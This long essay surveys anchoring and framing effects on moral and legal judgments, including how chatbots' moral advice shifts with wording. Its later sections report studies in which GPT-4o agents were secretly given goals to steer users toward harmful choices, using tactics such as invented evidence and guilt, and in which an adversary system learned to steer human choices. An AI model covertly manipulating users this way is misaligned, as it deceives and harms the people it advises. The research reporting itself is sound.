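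The dice experiment is also too small to give a precise estimate, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.4. All three experiments in the table of irrelevant numbers were statistically significant, but if the true effect were 0.62, three experiments of those sizes would all reach significance only about one time in seven. The three significant results could be luck, the true effect could be larger, or weaker results could have gone unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues call for replications of the existing legal experiments. A preregistered repeat of the dice experiment with about 260 lawyers would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, half the original size.

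### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

People may be open to anchors because they know how wrong an act was but not what number corresponds to it. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. The awards were still erratic when the researchers combined individuals into simulated juries.

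In Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade's *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, judgments on a scale from 0 to 6 were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Because dollar amounts have no upper limit, two jurors can both rate a company's conduct 5 out of 6 while one considers $200,000 a severe penalty and the other $20 million. If a lawyer proposes an amount, both jurors can use it as a starting point.

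The meta-analysis does not support this explanation's implication that an upper limit on awards should reduce anchoring. The anchoring effect was larger on closed scales than on open ones in one kind of study (0.79 against 0.54) and smaller in the other (0.75 against 1.07). A legal limit can itself become an anchor. Englich cites experiments in which limits on damages increased awards, and high limits on punitive damages also made awards more variable.

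### Why an irrelevant number has influence

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and adjust only until they reach an answer that seems sensible. Suppose a judge would accept any sentence from 4 to 8 months for the shoplifter. She would come down to 8 months if she started from 9, and go up to 4 if she started from 3. The explanation works less well for an anchor that already seems acceptable, because then she has no reason to adjust.

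If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one study, high hints about the lengths of rivers raised estimates by about 1,570 kilometers compared with low hints, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase the gap. People with the time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried, so this was an imperfect test. Röseler and colleagues reject the current version of the model but still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

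Englich and her colleagues favor an explanation called selective accessibility. In this account, a judge who considers a demand of 9 months first asks whether 9 months could be right and looks for reasons to support it, such as the shoplifter's many earlier offenses. Those reasons are still on her mind when she chooses the sentence. In the fourth experiment of their 2006 paper, legal experts threw dice and then sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory. They recognized incriminating words faster after a high number than after a low one.

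That result fits the selective accessibility model, but Röseler and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2021 that they regard as falsifying it. Englich also relied on an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly for people to notice influenced their estimates, but FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records two failed preregistered replications.

According to a third theory, scale distortion, the anchor changes what the possible answers mean. A sentence of 6 months seems lenient after a demand of 9 months and harsh after a demand of 3. The judge therefore expresses the same opinion of the shoplifter with a different number. The damages research gives this theory mixed support. Larger requests raised awards without changing how severe the harm seemed, as the theory predicts. But they also influenced judgments about who had caused the harm, which a distorted dollar scale cannot explain.

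The theories have different moral implications. If scale distortion is correct, the judge has a sound view of what the woman did but errs in translating it into months. Showing the judge the sentences in comparable cases might correct this. If selective accessibility is correct, the number has made the woman seem guiltier, and a better scale would not undo that. Bystranowski and colleagues think each theory may explain only part of the effect.

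The effect of anchors on moral judgments outside the law is less clear. People have to put numbers on what they owe a friend for a broken camera, or how much blame each partner bears for a failed business. Amounts of money resemble damages, so anchors could plausibly affect them too. Blame ratings may be more stable, if the agreement that Kahneman and colleagues found extends to everyday wrongs. The judgments about who caused an injury are the closest evidence here, but they come from simulated lawsuits, so they are weak support for conclusions about friends or families.

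### AI outputs as anchors

An AI system can give a judge a number by estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or by suggesting a sentence. Anchoring research implies that a risk score of 8 out of 10 should be a weaker anchor for the sentence than a suggestion of 8 months. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports a smaller or absent effect when the anchor measures something different from the judgment. In Englich's example, considering a possible height for the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin influences estimates of its height more than estimates of its width.

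A risk score can change a sentence without anchoring the judge, because the judge may treat it as evidence that the defendant is dangerous. This may be reasonable if the score is accurate and the law allows judges to consider it. To measure anchoring, an experimenter would have to vary the suggested sentence at random while keeping the case the same, and tell some judges that the number was random. Trust in the software could not explain any influence on those judges.

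In most of the legal experiments in Bystranowski and colleagues' collection, which covers work up to 2019, the numbers came from lawyers, laws and bystanders. The experiments cannot show whether judges would follow a number from a computer more or less than one from a computer science student.

Anchors can affect language models too. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) told six models that a roulette wheel had landed on a low or high number, then asked them the United Nations question and variations on it. He calculated the probability that each model assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers, and took the weighted average. The high number usually raised that average, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

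Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the rankings because the models might have learned about the famous experiment from their training text. The same risk applies to tests that use the original disease or trolley problems. The six models, which included GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, were small and far weaker than those people consult in 2026. The questions were also factual, so the results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer a question about punishment or debt.

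Valencia-Clavijo also cites two experiments on more capable models. Lou and Sun found that prompts intended to prevent anchoring had limited success with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Stureborg and colleagues found that when a model rated several qualities in turn, its earlier ratings influenced the later ones. If a school asked such a model to rate the seriousness of a student's offense and then the student's remorse, the first rating might influence the second.

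If a chatbot anchors on numbers in the user's question, it can repeat the user's number back as advice. A woman who asks whether $500 is fair compensation for a neighbor's ruined fence may get an answer near $500. She may then take this as a second opinion, although she supplied the figure herself.

### An adviser that starts with a "typical" figure

Suppose a woman cut her working hours for two years to care for her father, who then left equal shares of his estate to her and her brother. The brother asks a chatbot how much of his share he should give her. The chatbot might begin by saying that families typically settle on $10,000, or it might say $40,000. Neither figure comes from data on similar families.

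In the experiment with the computer science student, the judges' sentences moved about 36% as far as the demands did. If the brother responded the same way, he would decide on roughly $11,000 more after consulting the second chatbot than the first. That rate comes from prison sentences and may be quite wrong for family debts, but even a third of that rate would make a difference of more than $3,500.

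Reliable data would show only what families typically give carers, which may be too little. To conclude that he owes the typical amount, the brother needs a further reason, such as his sister having expected it.

He could instead work out a figure from the facts. If his sister provided 15 hours of care a week for 104 weeks, that is 1,560 hours, worth $31,200 at a hired carer's rate of $20 an hour. If he and his sister were equally responsible for their father, his half is $15,600. If the chatbot had asked for his own estimate before giving its figure, he could have compared the two. He might still object to a step in the calculation, for instance because his sister lived rent-free in their father's house, but a bare claim like "Families typically settle on $10,000" has no steps for him to dispute.

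## How the wording of a question changes an AI's moral advice

The wording of a question can change a chatbot's moral advice even when the question contains no number to anchor on. Suppose a woman is on an important work call when her roommate has a serious problem. She could ask a chatbot "Should I leave the call and help?" or "Should I stay on the call rather than help?" If it answers "no" to both, it advises her to stay in the first case and leave in the second. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to illustrate the best-known experiments on the subject.

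### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than people. Most models also had a yes–no bias, favoring one of the two words however the question was worded. A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" may prefer inaction or just the word "no". Asking "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" distinguishes the two biases, because a model that prefers inaction will answer "yes" and a model that prefers the word "no" will answer "no" again.

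*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and found both biases. The third, with 491 people, found them again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media reports that the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

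The models sometimes had an extreme bias toward inaction. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. Some of the models' apparent altruism may therefore be a bias against recommending change.

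The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behavior) did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This points to chatbot training as the source, although the comparison covers only one family of models and does not identify which part of the training was responsible. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of individual answers, and a rater who sees a sensible "no" to one question cannot tell that the model would also have answered "no" to the opposite question.

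All these results describe the models' text. Maier told Dolan that the experiments did not examine how users react to the advice.

### Separating the verdict from the word

Reversing a question shows that a model is inconsistent but not why. If a model answers "yes" when the instructions end with "answer yes or no", the cause may be its moral verdict, a bias toward the word "yes" or a bias toward the option listed first. The labels on the options can also affect the answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama 2, a small older model, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the model's apparent preferences.

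*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes a test designed to separate these influences. Huang gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million separate trials, mostly in July and August 2026. In each dilemma, one course of action serves the greater good by causing harm or breaking a moral rule, and the other follows the rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two.

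The first step is to ask "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action, changing only the verb. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" is. Then:

- z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favor)
- b = p₊ − p₋ measures the pull of the answer word, with negative values meaning a pull toward "no"

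Suppose a model is asked about lying to protect a refugee. It answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the lie. Then z is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, a slight leaning toward the lie, and b is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong bias toward answering "no". Someone who asked only one of these questions would conclude that the model condemns the lie if it was the first, or accepts the lie if it was the second. A model that endorsed the lie 60% of the time under both wordings would have the same z but a b of zero.

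The second step repeats both questions with "no" printed before "yes". The average of the two values of b gives the pull of the word itself, and half the difference between them gives the pull of the printed position. In the third step, the model answers with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no. The test varies which letter means "yes" and which option comes first, so any preference that remains is for the affirmative verdict itself. These are the results for three models with reasoning switched off:

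| Model | Ordinary reversed question | Pull of the word | Pull of the position | Pull of the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A value of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Most of this comes from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the option printed last. With "no" printed first, the implied value is −0.49. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because only 43% of the sets of questions planned for this model produced complete, readable answers.

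GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the ordinary yes/no test, since its score of −0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with lettered answers, it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. With a bias that large, an otherwise evenly divided model would agree 71% of the time that it approved of an action and 71% of the time that it opposed the same action. A yes/no question can miss this bias because the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so a bias against the word could cancel out a bias toward the verdict.

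However, Luna's result may not extend to other questions. Huang also ran a version that rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that "yes" endorsed acting for the greater good in one question and following the rule in the other. Luna's pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The original result may reflect how the model handles the words "approve" and "oppose" more than a general habit of agreeing.

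The newer models were not consistently better than the older ones. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but with reasoning off, the word, the position and the letter all affected its answers. Of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 20 had at least one bias that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. The biases also differed in direction, so the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is not a fixed trait of chatbots.

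### Why close cases are the most fragile

A model that is sure of its answer has little room to change it. To measure how sure the models were, Huang had them rate the acceptability of both courses of action on numerical scales, which involve no yes or no. The difference between the ratings, θ, runs from −1 to 1. The test then fits the yes/no answers to this formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, m is the model's susceptibility to the wording, and s is larger when the model's answers change more gradually with its ratings. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model favors neither course (θ = 0), it endorses the greater-good course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If it strongly favors the greater-good course (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test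 made up of easy questions would barely detect this susceptibility.

How much a small average bias shows about a model's stability therefore depends on how many dilemmas left the model close to evenly split. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the choice of answer word still had almost no effect on it, which is good evidence of stability. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three, so its small average bias is weak evidence of how it would handle a hard choice.

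### What reasoning and free-text answers change

Many models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. In Huang's test, this reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21, and those of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 each moved about 0.3 closer to zero. But reasoning did not remove every bias. At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its preference for a printed position but kept its preference for a word. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, while its result on the ordinary test hardly changed.

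Choosing a reasoning setting does not guarantee that the model reasons. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of trials.

Free-text answers avoid the choice between "yes" and "no". Huang asked models to state in their own words the single course of action they would take, and had two other models classify the answers. Of 23,035 answers, both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5%, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The decisions also agreed well with the numerical ratings (the typical correlation was 0.87). The models apparently had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which the yes/no format obscured.

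Ordinary chatbot advice may be less stable, because these prompts demanded one decision and never varied the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models personal dilemmas without any instructions, which is closer to everyday use. In 55% of cases, the verdict differed from the one the same model gave in a structured format. Some of that difference arises because free-form advice is hard to classify, and two human coders agreed on only 66% of the five-way labels. Still, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% in the structured format to 9.2% without instructions, and many answers offered support and practical suggestions instead. A user who describes a quarrel without asking who was wrong may get sympathy from a model that would have blamed him if asked.

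### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how negation affects moral judgments, using 16 models and 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" before giving reasons. The researchers counted agreement with the first statement, or disagreement with the second, as endorsing the robbery. By that measure, endorsement among models from US companies rose from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not".

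Across all 14 dilemmas, the changes varied by type of model:

| Models | Scored as endorsing the act, "should" | Scored as endorsing the act, "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models that anyone can download | 24% | 77% |
| Eight models from US companies | 25% | 34% |
| Four models from Chinese companies | 37% | 21% |

The scoring overstates how often the models endorsed the act. Two trained coders read 198 responses in full. The scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 of the 102 (38%) were not. In 25 of those 39, the model opposed the act, for example by disagreeing that the man should not rob the store and then arguing against robbery. Someone can also reject "he should not" because they think an act is permissible but not required, though the coders found only one response of that kind.

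After this correction, an estimated 34% of responses supported the act with the "should" wording and 26% with "should not", averaged across the models. The sample was small, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest a much smaller change in the models' apparent views than the raw figures for the small models do.

In the raw figures, the small models agreed with about 24% of the "should" statements and about 23% of the "should not" statements, so they disagreed with roughly three-quarters of both. Elkins and Chun suggest that such models react to words like "rob" and fail to process the "not", but a general tendency to answer "disagree", like Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no", would produce the same figures. Telling the two explanations apart would require a crossed test like Huang's.

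Reasoning also made models less sensitive to wording. Elkins and Chun measured this sensitivity as the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, two of which changed more than the negation. For Grok 4.1, the gap was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. These gaps are likely too large because they rely on the agree/disagree scoring.

### Who tells the story and what else it mentions

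Users usually give a chatbot a whole story, so wording has many more chances to affect the advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them without changing the conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the judging models' verdicts, no more than the 8.3% that changed when the models judged an identical text again.

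Changing the narration had a much larger effect, but the narrator's point of view probably explains only part of it. The third-person rewrite changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a rewrite that stayed in the first person still changed 21.3%. Both removed the forum's own expressions, so much of the effect may come from losing the style of a forum where most posters are told they did nothing wrong.

Sounding confident can also make a narrator more likely to be blamed. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he did not think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, such statements raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. This change may be reasonable,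 because a person's attitude toward a complaint can be a fair reason to judge them differently. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, in 54% of cases, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. This fits Huang's finding that wording matters most in close cases.

Details unrelated to the dilemma can influence the answer. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added 60 short texts and images, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, to moral questions. In cases with a clearly better option, unpleasant texts made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop probably came from adding any text at all, because unpleasant texts lowered the models' scores by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did. But in a test of everyday conduct,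 a small Gemma model was 53 points more likely to call an act wrong with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was less sensitive.

Social pressure can also change a model's answer without adding an argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored a particular answer, and collected 972,000 responses. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 32% of their right answers under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

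Kim and Flanigan conclude from their experiment that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad, but it is better evidence that models change their answers in response to an appeal to authority or popularity that gives no reason. How often they did so varied greatly: under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its correct moral answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%. The evidence for the paper's own conclusion is weaker because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark, "helpful" and "misleading" are in effect random labels, and we would expect the model to change its answers equally often under both kinds of pressure.

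### Attempts to make models less sensitive

The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction, but this has worked poorly. Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant details, which did not reliably help and made two of the small models more sensitive to them. Kim and Flanigan told models to judge independently of what others think. The models then resisted misleading pressure more often, but their resistance to helpful corrections increased by about as much. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made them more likely to yield to both misleading pressure and helpful corrections.

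Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to change the model's internal processing. They first measured sensitivity to framing on about 24,000 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, rewritten to keep the facts but change the emphasis. Three small models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. In the moral dilemmas, descriptions that emphasized a particular value changed 33% to 43% of decisions, compared with 12% to 14% for a plain paraphrase. More vivid descriptions of an option had little more effect than paraphrasing.

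Existing methods, which either prompt the models or adjust their internal activity, made the problem worse. The researchers' own method, VALIGN, pushes that activity toward the model's usual values and removes patterns linked to vividness and to the time frame of the consequences. It reduced the number of changed decisions for every type of framing they tested. However, it requires access to a model's internal workings, so developers could use it but ordinary users could not.

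Greater consistency is also not always an improvement. One of the rewrites described a post with a harmful ideology as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". These are emphasis frames, and a model that responds to them may be responding to a real consideration. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases to remove from a model is itself an ethical choice. That is true of omission bias, because a developer who removed it entirely would be taking a side on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes–no bias is hard to defend in this way, since no moral theory implies that a woman should both leave a call and stay on it.

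A more modest remedy is to ask each question and its opposite, then compare the answers. Elkins and Chun recommend this for high-stakes uses, though they have not tested whether it works. Huang's results give it some support, because the combined answers to opposite questions agreed well with the models' free-text decisions. Developers could apply the same check during training and penalize contradictory answers, which can't be detected when each answer is rated alone.

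### What one answer can tell a user

A chatbot's "no" reveals less about which way it leans if it would often say "no" either way. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, and she initially thinks it equally likely that the chatbot leans for or against reporting. If it answers "no" 90% of the time when it leans against and 20% when it leans in favor, a "no" raises the probability that it leans against to 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If those rates are 95% and 87%, the probability rises only to 52%. A user cannot see these rates, and the chatbot may sound equally confident in both cases.

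The nurse can learn more by starting a new conversation and asking whether she should keep quiet. If the chatbot says "no" again, its two answers contradict each other and she can't rely on either. If it says "yes", a preference for the word "no" cannot explain both answers, but omission bias still could, because both recommend doing nothing. Both answers also depend on the same account of what the colleague did, so she can try telling the story again from the colleague's side. If the advice changes, she should work out which details changed it and decide for herself whether they matter.

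## How AI systems reframe choices for the people they advise

A user's wording can change a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot's wording may change what the user decides. A chatbot can reframe a choice without anyone intending it, for example by summarizing an angry letter in a calm tone. It can also reframe a choice because a company has instructed it to push people toward one option. Most experiments on deliberate steering combine changes in wording with arguments, false claims or emotional pressure, so it is hard to tell how much the wording contributed.

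### Summaries that change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

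Few summaries turned praise into criticism or the reverse. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized the interviews, 11.2% of its summaries made a negative interview neutral, 8.6% made a neutral one negative, and 0.2% switched between positive and negative. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. One small model, Phi-3-mini, made that change in 21.2% of its summaries, and without this model the overall average would be about 19%.

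Some of these differences may be errors by the labeling model. It had to give every text one of three labels, so a trivial difference could change the label of a borderline text. The four models that wrote the summaries were also old and small by 2026 standards, so the average is a poor guide to current chatbots.

The experiment did not measure whether readers of the summaries made different decisions. Based on earlier framing research, Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone would influence readers. But a summary also leaves out facts, so it is closer to an emphasis frame than to an equivalence frame. If a hospital ethics committee reads a neutral summary of a family's desperate letter about a patient's treatment, its members may give the family's distress too little weight because of the tone, or misjudge the case because the summary omitted a doctor's promise.

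A summary can also favor one side by what it includes. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the original noticeably more than the middle third. If a minister defends a policy at the start of an interview and critics reply later, such a summary would help the minister even without loaded words.

### Classic problems posed by a chatbot

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on people's choices, with 1,648 participants in total. A chatbot asked each person about an everyday subject, such as music, and then posed one of six classic decision problems, using wording the researchers had fixed in advance.

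The opening conversation was either easy or demanding. In the easy version, people answered short questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the demanding version, they compared artists whose details depended on one another (for example, the third played as many shows as the second for half the pay of the first) and had to remember the fourth artist for later. People reported much more mental effort after the demanding version.

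In one of the six problems, a traffic accident has stranded 100 people in a tunnel, and a transportation officer has to choose between two plans. The first saves 25 people for certain, and the second has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. As in the disease problem, half the participants read about people saved and half about people who would die.

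Pilli and Nallur report their results as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that chose a given option. The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gap of a given size is more remarkable. A rise from 45% to 55% gives an h of 0.20, for example, while a rise from 5% to 15% gives 0.34. The conventional marks for small, medium and large are the same as for Cohen's d. Asterisks in the table show which effects were statistically significant:

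| Problem | What differed between versions | h after the easy conversation | h after the demanding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | "Saved" or "die" | 0.21 | 0.73* |
| Choice of restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Car or public transport | With or without a note on carbon emissions | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Road safety budget | Which division of the money was already in place | 0.78* | 0.79* |
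| Inherited money | Which investment the person already held | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| University jobs | Which job the person already had | 0.46* | 0.58* |

If opinion on the tunnel rescue is otherwise evenly split, an h of 0.21 means that about 55% choose the sure plan under one wording and 45% under the other, a gap of about 10 percentage points. An h of 0.73 means about 68% and 32%, a gap of about 36 points. The Many Labs gap for the disease problem, 27 points, lies between the two.

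The increase from 0.21 to 0.73 is less certain than Pilli and Nallur report. Only 177 people faced the tunnel problem, about 44 in each of the four groups. With groups that small, the margin of error for each h is about ±0.42, twice the margin they give. They report the increase as highly significant, but with the wider margins the p-value is about 0.08. The direction still fits earlier experiments they cite, in which mental load made people more susceptible to framing.

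The other two framing problems contribute less. The restaurant problem, an example of attribute framing, had no clear effect after either conversation. In the other problem, the note about carbon emissions gave people new information, so the two versions were not equivalent. The note also wrongly equated a saving of 9 kilograms a day with more than 21,700 kilograms a year, when the correct total is about 3,300.

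Two of the three status quo problems had strong effects, which hardly changed with the difficulty of the conversation. Some of this preference for the status quo is reasonable, because someone who already works at a university on the east coast would have to move across the country to take the other job. In the investment problem, where people read that switching would cost almost nothing, the status quo had no detectable effect. The effect in the budget problem is harder to explain this way, since moving a tenth of the money between two safety programs does not obviously cost anything.

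Classic framing and status quo effects can therefore occur in chatbot conversations, at least under some conditions. But in these experiments nobody answered the same problems on an ordinary questionnaire, so the results cannot show whether a chatbot makes people more or less susceptible to wording.

### Predicting who will be swayed

Pilli and Nallur also tested whether language models could predict each participant's choice. They gave GPT-4.1 the person's age, sex, nationality and similar details, along with the transcript up to the decision, and asked it to answer as that person would. It predicted 60% of choices correctly in the tunnel problem, 63% in the transport problem, 72% in the budget problem and 76% in the investment problem. Random guessing between two options would be right about half the time.

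The model could have reached these figures without understanding the individuals. When the researchers replaced people's replies in the transcripts with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the model was apparently using the general form of the conversation rather than what each person had said. A model can also beat random guessing by predicting the more popular option for everyone.

GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated the framing effect in the tunnel problem. When told only that it was a participant in a study, it showed an effect size (h) of 1.77 after the easy conversation and 2.45 after the demanding one, compared with 0.21 and 0.73 for people. A system that relied on these simulations would predict that almost everyone follows the wording.

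To exploit framing, a system would have to identify the people who would choose differently under another wording, which takes more than predicting their choices under one wording. Each participant in the experiment saw only one version, so the results cannot show how well the model would identify these people.

The evidence better supports the cruder tactic of raising a decision when a user is tired from a long conversation, which would require no knowledge of the individual. Pilli and Nallur warn that a system could use its predictions to manipulate people, though they also suggest using those predictions to present options more clearly to users at risk of bias.

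### Agents with a hidden goal

Unlike the experiments discussed so far, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, instructed some versions of the AI to mislead people. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first, a neutral agent, had to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a particular harmful option. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and points, plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics.

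Each person considered three hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist or one with hidden subscription fees, while the harmful responses to personal problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. People rated all four options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The table gives the share of decisions that changed for the worse or for the better:

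| Agent | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Personal problems: worse | Personal problems: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Switching from one harmful option to another counts as a change for the worse, so not all these people had started with the best choice. Many purchase decisions also changed for the worse after a conversation with the neutral agent. The hidden goal raised the share of decisions that changed for the worse by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for personal problems. The list of tactics made no detectable difference, presumably because the model could already persuade people without it.

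Most participants noticed nothing wrong. Among those deciding on purchases, 87% found the agent with only a hidden goal helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of influence without being asked. For the agent with the list of tactics, the figures were 79% and 29%.

Only one tactic on the list, which Sabour and colleagues call "justify", is clearly a form of reframing. It means presenting a disadvantage as a benefit, for instance by calling an expensive product an investment in yourself. The third agent used it in 15.8% of its replies about purchases and 8.8% of those about personal problems. The agent more often promised pleasure (29.8% and 45.8%) or diverted attention from drawbacks (23.1% and 14.4%). It less often invented evidence (3.9% and 1.9%) or tried to make people feel guilty (2.4% and 5.1%).

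These percentages measure how often the agent used each tactic, not how well each tactic worked. A single invented expert opinion might matter more than ten flattering descriptions. To isolate the effect of reframing, researchers would have to limit an agent to that tactic. The scenarios also did not require people to judge what was morally right. The conflict with a friend comes closest, but its options were ways of coping, not views about what one friend owes another.

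### Learning from people's choices

A system can also learn to steer people by trial and error, without a list of tactics or even a conversation. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose, then used it to train a second system, the adversary, to move choices toward a target. The adversary succeeded with people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response and making a social decision.

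In the first task, the adversary controlled the rewards people received for their choices and did not describe the options. Someone who picks an option more often because it has just rewarded them is responding to experience, even if the system arranged the reward to produce that response. The experiment is therefore evidence that a machine can discover and exploit regularities in human choice, but not that it can do so by changing words. A chatbot company could apply the same method to wording by testing many phrasings and keeping the ones that most often lead users to the choice it wants, without anyone at the company needing to know that those phrasings work by framing.

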